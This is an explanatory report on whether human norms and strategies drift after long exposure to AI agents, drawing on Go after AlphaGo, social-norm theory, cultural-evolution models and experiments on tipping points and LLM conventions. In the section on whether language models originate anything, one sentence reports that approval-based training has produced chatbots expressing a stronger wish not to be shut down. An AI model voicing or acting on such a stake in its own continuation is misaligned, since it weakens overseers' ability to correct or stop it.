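# How human norms and strategies change after long exposure to AI agents

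## What it means for norms and strategies to drift

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Players usually begin near the corners, often on the point four lines in from both edges. An opponent can invade such a corner by playing on the 3-3 point, diagonally behind that stone, and the invasion reliably takes the corner. Go teachers used to forbid it in the opening because, as Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, the textbook sequence leaves the other side with too much "influence", the power that stones have over the open board around them. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, invaded early anyway, but left out some of the customary exchanges so that it gave away less. Professionals adopted the idea. A writer for the American Go Association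 thought a teacher would have screamed at the move a year earlier, but had since seen Ke Jie, whom many considered the best player in the world, invade with Black's second stone. A young professional could easily learn the early invasion from an older colleague who had learned it from AlphaGo's games. The way of playing would then have passed from a program to a person, and on to somebody who never studied the program.

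Researchers have started to ask whether the same thing happens outside board games. People now bargain with automated negotiators, rehearse arguments with chatbots and send messages worded by a chatbot, and they may carry some of what they pick up into their dealings with one another. It is hard to tell whether they have without first defining our terms, because "AI is changing how we behave" can describe anything from a person following one piece of advice to a population adopting new ideas about good manners.

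### Agents, strategies and exposure

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own moves or words in an interaction, such as a Go engine, a chatbot or an automated negotiator. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, use a broader definition that includes recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post. The narrower definition excludes these because most of what they show people is other people's work.

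A strategy is a general rule for acting in a kind of situation, so a person can use it in cases they have never met before. Memorising AlphaGo's first twelve moves does not give a Go player a strategy, but learning to invade at the 3-3 point whenever the opponent's wall would face nothing valuable does. Professionals seem to have done more than memorise. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that professionals' moves improved after AlphaGo even where they differed from the move a program would have chosen. An AI-originated tactic is a way of acting that people did not use, or had rejected, until an AI system used it. The early 3-3 invasion is an example of a tactic people had rejected.

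Drift is gradual, cumulative change in a population's behaviour or expectations, whether or not anyone intends it. One person's new habit is not drift. Nor does the word imply decline, since Go professionals drifted towards stronger play. (Evolutionary theorists also speak of random drift, where chance alone decides which variant people copy. That is a narrower idea.)

Exposure is repeated contact with an AI agent's behavior, and it need not be first-hand. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that before AI programs, Go players learned by studying and discussing top players' tournament moves, and that AlphaGo's unorthodox tactics gave them something new to discuss.

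Chatbots expose people to new ways of acting, as books and television do, but a chatbot also answers the particular thing a person said, adapts as the conversation goes on, and lets the person try a line again to see how the reply changes. This is closer to practice than to reading. A handful of models do this with an enormous number of people. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises an interview with the newsletter Big Technology in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months before, and that 250 million people a week used its voice features. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. These figures measure reach rather than learning, since a weekly user may have asked only one question about the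 weather, which would not teach them a new strategy such as a bargaining tactic.

Because so many people use so few models, it is hard to tell how a shared change in behavior spread. If a million people start softening their refusals in the same way, they may have picked up the habit from one another, or each may have picked it up separately from the same model. Models that mirror their users complicate this further, because they may only strengthen the different habits each person already had, rather than spread a common one.

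### When a habit becomes a norm

Behaviour can drift a long way without any norm changing. The clearest account of the difference is the one that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), which defines a social norm by what people believe about one another. Take a rule R, a population P, and a type of situation S in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies in S, and prefers to follow it on condition that two beliefs hold:

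- an *empirical expectation*, that enough people in P follow R in situations of type S;
- a *normative expectation*, that enough people in P think one ought to follow R there. Some people also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them.

A rule is a social norm when people prefer to follow it only if they believe that others follow it and expect them to follow it. They would no longer want to comply if they stopped believing either of these things. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it, if enough people know the rule and would follow it once they believed that others did.

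Bicchieri's example of a habit that falls short of being a norm is brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everybody does it, and would continue even if they heard that their neighbours had stopped. Queueing for a bus is different, because a person who moved to a town where everyone pushed aboard and nobody frowned at it would probably soon push too.

An AI could easily produce a shared habit like tooth-brushing. Suppose most of an office learns from a chatbot to end every email with a list of next steps. This might remain just a common habit for years. It becomes a norm when people include the list because their colleagues do, and because they think a colleague would find an email without one careless. Changes in vocabulary would mostly belong to a third category, convention. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, uses that word for things like table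 settings and sign languages, where people who want to coordinate have no reason to deviate once the others have settled on a way of doing something.

What people privately approve of is often a poor guide to what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Asking only about the landlords' own views would have missed their belief about other landlords, which was the one that mattered. The same encyclopedia notes that long-settled norms can collapse suddenly, as happened with smoking in public without asking, and calls such changes poorly understood. Sudden collapses may happen partly because people differ in how many others must follow a norm before they will follow it too. Behaviour could then drift slowly for years before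 expectations change.

By Bicchieri's standard, the change in the Go opening was mostly a change of strategy. Teachers did say that pupils ought not to invade early, but she separates an "ought" of prudence, as in "you ought to drive on the right if you want to live", from an "ought" of duty. The teachers' advice was nearly all prudence, because they thought the move was bad. The Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'* describes how professionals also saw early invasions as the work of petty, narrow-minded players, and anyone who avoided the move for fear of that judgement was following something like a norm. Still, the taboo gave way once a program had shown that the move worked. Norms of honesty or fairness require people to give something up, and people already know that cheating can benefit them, which is a reason to be careful about reasoning from board games to manners.

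### Four stages

A new norm develops from contact with an AI agent in four stages. The AI influences how people behave while it is present, the change persists when it is absent, people pass the behavior on to others, and they come to expect it of one another. Evidence that one stage has occurred does not show that the next has.

An AI's influence on people is easiest to demonstrate while it is present. Researchers randomly assign people to play, bargain or write with or without an agent, and compare their behavior during the session. A resemblance between heavy users and their chatbot would not be enough to show influence, because people pick tools that suit them, chatbots adapt to their users, and the models learned to write from human text.

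Carryover is behaviour that people acquire with an AI and keep when the AI is gone or their partner is human. To show it, researchers have to remove the AI and measure behaviour again, with a comparison group that spent the same time on the task unaided. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and others in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate. Steering assistance made them less likely to return each other's concessions, and the effect persisted after the assistance ended. Behaviour observed while someone is still using a chatbot can't demonstrate carryover, however fluent the person has become. An effect that lasts only ten minutes after the AI is removed counts, but it doesn't show what years of use will do.

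To show that a tactic passed from person to person, we need a learner who never saw an AI use it. Rising popularity isn't enough, because everyone may have learned the tactic from the same program. Outside the laboratory, it soon becomes hard to trace where a tactic came from. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) points out that once AlphaGo's novelties are ordinary professional repertoire, a later player can use one without any reference to AlphaGo. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested transmission experimentally. They arranged people in five successive generations, each learning a puzzle from the one before, and placed machine players only in the earliest. The machines had found a strategy that people almost always miss, which is to accept early losses in order to reach larger gains.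 In 9 of 15 such populations, some people in every later generation used it, although from the third generation on there was no machine left to watch. In 14 of 15 all-human populations, nobody found it. This is unusually clean evidence of transmission, but the puzzle had a score and most learners copied whoever had earned the most, so we can infer little from it about obligations.

To show that shared expectations have changed, researchers have to ask people what they think others do and what they think others believe one should do, and find that both answers have changed. Ideally, they would also change those beliefs and test whether behaviour follows. Counting how many people behave a certain way or asking whether they personally approve can't replace these questions. Yasseri and colleagues similarly write that carryover becomes a stable norm only with shared expectations and reinforcement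 across many interactions.

A single experiment can collect measures for several stages, but its design limits what they mean. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) analysed 236 people who had played in groups of three humans and one bot. About half the groups were told that the fourth player was human, and the rest that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Each contributed token therefore returned 0.375 to its giver and 1.5 to the group. Players then took part in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, which tested whether cooperation persisted outside the group, and answered questions about both expectations. The label made no detectable difference to any of these measures, and the researchers could rule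 out an effect on contributions larger than 5 tokens. Because every group included a bot, the experiment can compare a bot that people think is human with one they think is an AI, but it cannot show whether playing with bots changes people. The sessions were also short, averaging 17 minutes.

The stages can also occur out of order, with an expectation forming before any carryover. For example, an employer who has never used a chatbot may already expect every applicant's letter to be flawless, and applicants who guess this will act on it.

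### Advice, opinions and manners towards machines

A driver who follows a navigation system's instruction to turn left is taking advice, and the behaviour stops when the device is removed. Yasseri and colleagues review a large literature on this kind of reliance, in which people sometimes trust automated recommendations too much, sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, and sometimes prefer its judgement to a human's. These findings concern whether people accept an output, and they bear on drift only if people keep acting the same way unprompted.

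A change of opinion is also different from a drift in norms or strategies. A chatbot may change someone's mind about taxation for months without changing how that person argues or bargains. People can also be persuaded by a tactic without learning to use it. Even a new opinion about conduct may not change what a person does. For example, someone who comes to believe that white lies are harmless may tell no more of them than before, especially if they think their friends would mind.

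The hardest mistake to avoid is treating a change in how people behave toward machines as a change in the norms between people. People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, which Yasseri and colleagues call the machine penalty, and they exploit such partners more readily and with less guilt. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma they describe, bots drew out more cooperation than humans did until participants learned that their partners were bots. Habits like these could become a norm about machines without affecting how people treat each other. Someone can be curt with a chatbot and still be courteous to colleagues, so a researcher interested in norms between people would have to study how people behave with one another.

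## What cultural transmission theory predicts

A habit that one person picks up from a chatbot affects other people only if they copy it, and people are selective about whom they copy. Researchers in cultural evolution have modelled this selectivity mathematically for about half a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) traces the tradition to work by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and by Boyd and Richerson, in the 1970s and early 1980s. Their models describe people learning from other people, but they still give fairly definite predictions about which AI-originated tactics should last. The predictions for a strategy in a game differ from those for a norm.

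### Variation, transmission and selection

In this field, culture means information that people acquire from one another and that can affect what they do. Examples include recipes, Go openings and ideas about what is rude. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that there are different ways of doing the same thing. Transmission means that these ways pass from person to person through watching or teaching, usually with some loss. Selection means that people adopt some ways more readily than others because they are useful, popular or easy to fit in with existing habits. In Europe between 1300 and 1600, gunpowder from China added a new way of fighting (variation), the printing press changed how ideas travelled (transmission), and a revived taste for classical ideals changed which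 ideas people took up (selection).

Cultural transmission only loosely resembles genetic inheritance. People inherit genes only from their parents, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that they also learn from teachers, peers, books and the internet, and that learning from peers changes a culture faster than learning from parents. A "generation" in these models can therefore be any group of learners that takes over from the last, such as each year's recruits at a firm.

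### Whom people copy

People seldom pick somebody at random to imitate. Theorists call their preferences transmission biases, and mean nothing disapproving by it.

Success-biased copying means choosing whom to learn from by how well they perform. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (2024) gives the examples of people who imitate the best fishers, hunters or yam growers. It also cites a tournament of learning strategies in which most of the winners combined this kind of copying with learning for themselves, so imitating the best performer is a good but incomplete rule. Members of a group that follows this rule become more alike, according to *Formalising prestige bias* (2024). If the best performer anyone can find is an AI agent with millions of users, people could become much more alike than they do when each village has its own best hunter.

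Success is often hard to judge, because a negotiator's results may be confidential, or a Go player may win only because the opponent blundered forty moves after the opening. Learners then copy people whom others respect, a tendency called prestige bias. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) argues that natural selection favoured the ability to identify the most successful people to copy, and a tendency to flatter them in order to stay close and copy them better. For example, in 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the century, called one reply in a common opening poor. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that the move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, yet it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards.

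A tactic that originated with an AI can spread through either bias. Some players will adopt it because the program wins, and others because a champion such as Ke Jie has adopted it.

Conformity has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Conformity in mate choice* sets out Boyd and Richerson's definition, in which a learner conforms if she is more likely to adopt the majority's behaviour than she would be by copying one person at random. If 60% of an office signs off emails with "Best", a newcomer who copies a random colleague will do so 60% of the time. If newcomers do it 75% of the time, they are conforming. Much evidence for "following the crowd" doesn't meet this standard. For example, Beheim cites earlier work showing that Go players choose moves partly because they are popular, even after accounting for how well the moves perform and each player's past preferences. Copying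 other players at random could produce the same effect.

The strict definition matters because conformity works against anything new. A tactic that 5% of people have learned from a chatbot will spread to fewer than 5% of conformist newcomers, unless its success or the standing of its users outweighs the bias. Once most people use the tactic, conformity speeds up its adoption and then makes it harder to displace.

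In random drift, nobody prefers any variant, and some become common while others disappear by luck. This happens faster in small groups. Archaeologists have used drift as a baseline. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how Neiman compared the variety of decoration on ancient pottery from southern Illinois with the variety that chance copying would produce. A mismatch suggests that people preferred some designs, but a match is weaker evidence of drift than it seems. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found in *You Name It* that the overall distribution of babies' first names resembles pure random drift, even though almost entirely predictable forces drive the rise and fall of each name. A word that becomes popular after the release of ChatGPT might therefore have done so anyway, and the overall pattern of word use may not show whether ChatGPT was the cause.

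The shape of a tactic's adoption curve is also evidence, though probably weak, of whether people learned the tactic from one another or each picked it up separately from an AI. New practices typically spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few people remain to convert. Henrich (2001) showed that models in which people only weigh the evidence for themselves do not generally produce this curve, while models of biased copying do, especially those that include some conformity. But the number of chatbot users has probably followed an S-shaped curve too, so a tactic that every user learned directly from the chatbot would also spread along one.

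### How AI could alter all three processes

*Machine culture* argues that intelligent machines affect cultural variation, transmission and selection. The effect on variation is the clearest. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. No person could play that many, so people rely on what earlier players worked out, which limits how far they stray from it. A program that learns from scratch doesn't have this limit. Programs can also add variety by recombining existing ideas. The paper's example is an early image generator that drew an armchair in the shape of an avocado.

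Chatbots mostly affect transmission, because they store and teach what people have written. This could preserve practices that would otherwise die out by chance, including languages with few speakers. It could equally weaken them, because a model trained on little text from a community will tend to edit its members' writing towards the habits of other communities.

Much of what the paper reports on selection concerns recommender systems, which this report does not count as AI agents. But when a chatbot suggests one way of declining an invitation out of the dozens in its training data, it is also selecting on behalf of everyone who asks. People in turn select by rating a model's answers during training and by choosing which product to use.

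These predictions are more a research programme than a set of findings. The paper labels its table of possible effects "tentative conjectures", and most of its hard evidence that machine inventions have entered human practice comes from Go. Its list of ways AI might matter is long enough to cover almost any outcome, including both a loss of cultural variety and fragmentation into private cultures. The predictions become more useful when someone specifies the conditions a particular tactic needs to last.

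### Three conditions, and a calculation

Some of the same researchers have tried to do that. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, propose that an AI can change how people solve problems for good only if its strategy meets three conditions:

- It is hard for people to discover, since otherwise they would have found it without the AI.
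- People can learn it and teach it to others.
- It is visibly better, so that learners know whom to copy.

AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how an AI's discovery can fail to become human understanding. It solved a problem that had occupied scientists for decades, but it has not given biologists a new intuition about how proteins fold. They use its predictions, and without it they could predict protein shapes no better than before. The authors think most AI systems in schools and offices fail earlier, because they convey strategies people already have. The puzzle experiment with successive groups of learners tested the three conditions in a setting built to satisfy them.

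How learnable does a tactic have to be? An invented example gives a feel for it. One member of a group of eight has learned a tactic from an AI that is no longer available. Eight newcomers replace the group, and each acquires the tactic with probability *t*. It dies out only if all eight fail, so it survives the generation with probability

1 − (1 − *t*)⁸.

To survive four generations, a tactic has to be passed on in each one. If three learners in ten can pick it up (*t* = 0.3), its chance of surviving is about 94% for one generation and 79% for four. If one in ten can (*t* = 0.1), the chance is 57% for one generation and 11% for four. The easier tactic will therefore probably outlast the AI by several generations, but the harder one probably won't.

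The calculation assumes that all of the next learners can copy a single surviving user, which requires each of them to notice that person, see that the tactic works and get a chance to watch. This is a strong assumption even in a laboratory. In the puzzle experiment, each learner could see the scores of only five players, drawn at random from the previous eight. A given learner would therefore have a five in eight chance of seeing a lone user. This lowers the effective value of *t* from 0.3 to about 0.19, and the tactic's chance of surviving that generation from 94% to 81%. At *t* = 0.1, the chance of survival falls from 57% to 40%. A tactic is therefore most likely to be lost just after it arrives. Once four of the eight players use it, every learner sees at least one of them and the problem disappears.

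Groups outside the laboratory are usually larger, which makes a tactic much more likely to survive. With eighty learners instead of eight, a tactic with *t* = 0.1 has a 99.9% chance of lasting four generations, if every learner can still find a user to copy. But only about one person in ten would know it, and a tactic that rare would do little to support a norm.

The example also removes the AI after the first generation, but people still use chatbots. The same model can reintroduce a tactic that has died out among people, so the tactic can last longer than the arithmetic suggests.

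### Why norms are harder to move

A Go player who learns to invade the corner early benefits even if nobody else ever plays that way, whereas the benefit of following a norm depends on how many other people follow it.

Suppose two firms need to agree on a change to a contract. The old norm is to raise it at a meeting, and the new one is to send a written proposal first. If both firms expect a meeting, each gains 1. If both expect a written proposal, they finish faster and each gains 2. If they expect different things, they waste time and gain nothing. When a share *x* of possible partners uses the new norm, a firm can expect to gain 2*x* by adopting it and 1 − *x* by keeping the old one. Switching is better only when 2*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means more than a third of partners must have switched already. Until then, a firm that switches alone does worse, even if the new norm is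 visibly better and all the firms would gain by switching together.

If 20% of encounters are with AI agents that always send a written proposal, and a share *h* of the humans does the same, the chance of meeting the new norm is 0.2 + 0.8*h*. This exceeds one third when *h* exceeds one sixth, so the share of people needed to establish the norm falls from 33% to about 17%. AI agents could therefore tip a population into a norm that people had been unable to reach by themselves.

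The argument also applies to new norms that are no better than the old one. If both norms benefit people equally, 50% of people must adopt the new one for it to become established without the AI agents, and about 38% with them. If the new norm benefits people half as much, the AI agents lower the required share from 67% to 58%. They therefore make even a worse norm easier to establish, though it remains much harder to establish than an equally beneficial one.

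The argument collapses if people behave differently towards machines. Someone who knows which partners are AI agents can send written proposals to them and go on holding meetings with humans. Encounters with AI agents then tell her nothing about what to do with a person, and the share of humans needed goes back up to a third. If people recognise the agents half the time, the encounters that seem human include some unrecognised machines, and the figure lands in between:

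| Gain from matching on the new norm / the old norm | No AI agents, or people always recognise them | 20% AI agents, recognised half the time | 20% AI agents, never recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| 1 / 2 | 67% | 63% | 58% |

In at least some games, people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with a human. By this reasoning, a law requiring AI agents to identify themselves would also make them less able to shift norms between people.

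Payoffs leave out another obstacle. The contract example is only a convention, whereas a social norm in Bicchieri's sense also requires a normative expectation. An AI agent's consistent behaviour may convince someone that the behaviour is common, but it is much weaker evidence of what people would disapprove of.

### Tipping points

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a norm flips once enough people have abandoned it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. They saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then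 introduced confederates, a "committed minority" who used a different name whatever anyone else did.

The ten groups formed five pairs, one group in each with a minority below 25% and the other with a minority of 25% or more. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name. All five larger minorities succeeded, with 72% to 100% of the other players adopting it. The largest minority to fail made up 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed made up 25%. In one pair, the two minorities differed by a single person.

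Both names paid the same in this game, so by the reasoning of the contract example people should have kept the old name until half of their partners had changed. They switched sooner because they went by recent experience. Centola and colleagues modelled players who choose whatever would have earned the most against their last dozen partners. When a quarter of all encounters involve the new name, about 1.4% of runs of twelve will contain a majority for it by chance, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the share is 15%. Each player who switches after such a run makes another one more likely. The longer the players' memory, the larger the minority has to be, though in the model it stays well below half. Real people probably also don't know the true share of others who follow a norm, so the percentages in the table may be too high.

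Centola and colleagues write that 25% should not be taken as a universal figure, and ten groups would hardly be enough to establish one. Participants also had no attachment to the name they had been using. Adding a preference for the established name to the model only slightly raised the minority needed to change it, but that was a simulation, and a name for a stranger's face is very different from an idea of fairness.

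AI agents that never adjust to their partners would act as a committed minority, and a company could enlarge that minority by selling more of them. Chatbots that mirror their users would instead add to the majority.

AI agents can also form conventions with each other. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar naming game with no human participants. Each population was made up of copies of one large language model, usually 24. The agents chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch, and had a record of only their last five rounds. All four models tested reached agreement, three of them within about 15 rounds.

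The populations also developed a preference that individual models did not have. When offered only Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history chose each about half the time, so testing one copy alone would not have revealed the preference. By the third round, agents were leaning towards M. After one sequence of failed matches, an agent picked M 85% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the two letters throughout that sequence, it picked Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this added up until whole populations tended to settle on M.

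Committed minorities could overturn these conventions, but the size they needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter with no minority pushing them. In the human experiment, the threshold fell between 21% and 25%. The much wider range among language models is a good reason not to use groups of them as stand-ins for groups of people. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are of little use now. The experiment shows that AI agents could bring shared habits that nobody designed into human groups. It did not test whether people would adopt those habits, because Ashery and colleagues left mixed groups of humans and language models to future work.

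### Do language models originate anything?

The argument so far assumes that AI systems have something new to pass on. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues doubt this of language models. They think it is a mistake to see these models as intelligent agents, and compare them to print, markets and bureaucracies, as a technology "allowing humans to take advantage of information other humans have accumulated". On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data. Farrell and Shalizi restate the position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and call the opposing view a category error.

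If Farrell and colleagues are right, a tactic that somebody learns from a chatbot nearly always came from other people. A model could therefore greatly change how tactics are transmitted and selected while adding few new ones. They also expect a model to do best on situations that are common in its training data and worst on rare ones, which could make people's behaviour more uniform. They allow that a model can recombine what it has learned and might find patterns no single person could see.

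The standard reply to this objection comes from Go. Beheim grants that the objection probably holds for the 2016 AlphaGo, which started from human games, but notes that later programs learned with no human data. Professionals who learn from AlphaGo Zero are therefore not learning what earlier players knew. This refutes the claim that AI in general cannot originate a strategy. It is a weaker reply to Farrell and colleagues, who were writing about large models trained on human text and images and set aside more agent-like systems.

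The two kinds of system are also merging. *Machine culture* noted in 2023 that developers were adding reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo, to models that generate text. Trial and error can take a model beyond its training text when results can be scored, such as whether a program runs or who wins a game. Politeness and fairness can't be scored this way. The nearest equivalent is approval from people who rate the model's answers, and training on approval has sometimes produced conduct developers never intended, such as chatbots expressing a stronger wish not to be shut down. So the objection is weaker for strategies with a measurable result than for manners, though it doesn't fully hold for manners either.

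AI models can change norms without inventing any new behaviour. For example, if a model recommends to everybody a way of apologising that only 2% of people use, the way people apologise may change a lot.

### Cheap copying and average success

Being able to copy good tactics easily from an AI would not necessarily make people better off. Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that easy copying need not raise a population's average success, a result that became known as Rogers' paradox. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, explain it with mushrooms. A forager who tests unfamiliar mushrooms risks poisoning herself to learn which are safe, and anyone who copies her learns the same thing without the risk. While copiers are rare, they do very well, because most of the people they imitate have done their own testing. As copying spreads, fewer people test, the group is slower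 to notice when conditions change, and copiers increasingly imitate one another's outdated habits. This continues until copiers do no better than testers. Testers do as well as they would have done alone, so the group's average is the same as before anybody copied.

Boyd and Richerson found that the result holds under several complications, including copiers who can identify the people who did their own testing. They also found that copying does raise the average if it lets people build up skills that nobody could work out in one lifetime, or if it makes individual learning more efficient, for example because people test things themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. Henrich and McElreath think copying does both in humans, but that building up skills matters far more.

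Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI to the model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who had found it survived the step with probability 0.93, and the rest with probability 0.85. Learning alone carried a small penalty and succeeded 66% of the time. Copying the AI carried no penalty, and the AI's knowledge equalled the population's average one step earlier, a reasonable simplification of how Farrell and colleagues see language models. The population's average success settled at 0.58, the same as with no AI. Making the AI unavailable whenever people would do better learning alone greatly reduced their reliance on it but did not change average success.

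Average success rose when people used the AI critically, consulting it first and then working the problem out themselves if its answer was bad. This approach fails only when both methods fail, which happens in about 15% of cases if the AI is right 60% of the time and a person's own learning works 63% of the time. But it works only if people recognise a bad answer, and Collins and colleagues cite evidence that people often take a model's output to be correct when it isn't.

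Average success also rose when the AI could learn about the world for itself, through self-play or by testing code, if it usually reached the right conclusions. An AI that was often wrong lowered average success unless people checked its conclusions. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extends the simulation to several AI systems and finds that directing each learner to a suitable source can also resolve the paradox.

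These simulations apply more to strategies than to norms, because the best behaviour in them depends on the environment, not on what other people choose. They imply that a tactic's popularity is weak evidence of its value. A researcher who found that half the country had learned a bargaining tactic from chatbots would still have to check whether the people using it got better deals.

In their last set of simulations, Collins and colleagues assumed that relying on the AI weakens a person's own ability. Each time somebody copied from the AI, their success rate at individual learning fell by a tenth. When the AI was the only source to copy, average success fell below the level that critical users had otherwise reached. When people could also copy from other people, which carried a larger penalty but no loss of skill, they gradually stopped using the AI and average success stayed high.

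## Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go professionals are probably the best-documented people to have learned from an AI. They play their important matches without computers, and archives hold complete records of their games, some centuries old. Go programs are now so much stronger than any human that researchers can use them to grade every move in those records. This lets researchers compare how the profession played before and after 2016, which would be impossible for most habits people might pick up from a chatbot.

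### AlphaGo and the corner invasion

A Go stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. White receives a few extra points at the end for moving second.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one, and one of its moves was so unusual that the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. DeepMind did not release the program, so until free engines of similar strength appeared in 2017, other players could study only its games.

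Suppose Black has a stone in the lower left corner, four lines from each edge. The early 3-3 invasion that professionals took from AlphaGo's games typically starts like this:

1. White plays one line closer to both edges, diagonally behind Black's stone.
2. Black plays directly below the original stone, which stops White from spreading along the bottom.
3. White plays directly above the invading stone and starts up the left side.
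4. Black plays directly above the original stone, making a wall of three stones that faces the rest of the board.
5. White advances a little further up the side to give the corner stones more room.

In the textbook sequence, White then played a stone under the bottom end of the wall. Black blocked it, White connected it to the corner, and Black added one more stone to remove a weakness. This gave White a small, safe corner and Black a solid wall. AlphaGo left out these four moves, so Black's wall was less solid and White could still attack it later.

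People had misjudged the invasion because the wall is hard to value. The corner is worth a definite number of points, but the wall helps only in fights that may come a hundred moves later. Players had to estimate its value from experience and what their teachers told them. A program that has played millions of games against itself has a much better basis for the estimate.

### Grading the moves

To grade a move, researchers compare it with the move an engine would have made in the same position. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* calls the difference the Human–AI Gap:

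gap = V(engine's move) − V(player's move),

where V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. If the engine's choice would give Black a 52% chance and the move Black actually played gives 50%, the gap is two percentage points. It is zero when the player finds the engine's move.

The researchers used the open-source engine Leela Zero to calculate the gap for almost 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and early 2020. The average move lost 3.5 points, but half lost less than 1.7, so a minority of bad mistakes accounted for much of the loss. The gap barely changed between AlphaGo's match and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. After that it fell markedly, but only in the first 50 moves. From move 50 to about move 140, where the fighting is usually most complicated, professionals played no better than before.

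The researchers think the delay occurred because AlphaGo's games showed players only the moves it chose. An open-source engine also shows how it would answer any alternative, and how much each choice changes the odds of winning. The paper describes this as seeing the engine's "reasoning process", which overstates it, since the engine gives numbers and sequences of moves but no explanation for them. Still, players could now use an engine to test their ideas in any position. This fits the idea that people have to be able to learn a strategy, and not just watch it win, before it can last.

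The best evidence that engines caused the gains comes from Korean professionals who were doing military service when the engines came out. They couldn't use the engines, and they showed no improvement. This counts against the alternative explanation that players needed a year or two to digest AlphaGo's games. However, soldiers presumably also had less time for Go and fewer strong opponents.

A study by Choi and others in the *Strategic Management Journal* found a similar pattern in 749,190 professional moves, with the largest gains early in the game. According to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), move quality was stable until a free engine came out in early 2017, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. This engine came out some months before Leela Zero, so the turning point is only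 approximate. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones, perhaps because they spent more time with engines or had fewer habits to unlearn.

The Human–AI Gap can't by itself distinguish learning from cheating. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine during an online match, and later confessed. Over the first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her 51 other matches. Cheating is much harder in a playing hall, so most of the improvement across the profession must have come from what players had learned. That improvement counts as carryover because they kept playing better without the engine.

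### New moves, and whether players memorised them

Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves over a much longer period, from 1950 to 2021. They graded only the first 60 moves of each game, using KataGo, one of the strongest engines now available. KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns for each move, 58 billion in all, and they compared the win rate after the player's move with the win rate after the engine's. They also adjusted for who was playing, so that a change in the mix of players would not look like an improvement. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years and then rose steeply after 2016 and 2017.

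They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence found in no earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the first ten had not, the tenth was the novel move. Novel moves should come later as the database grows, because there are more old games to match. After superhuman engines arrived, novel moves suddenly began to come earlier.

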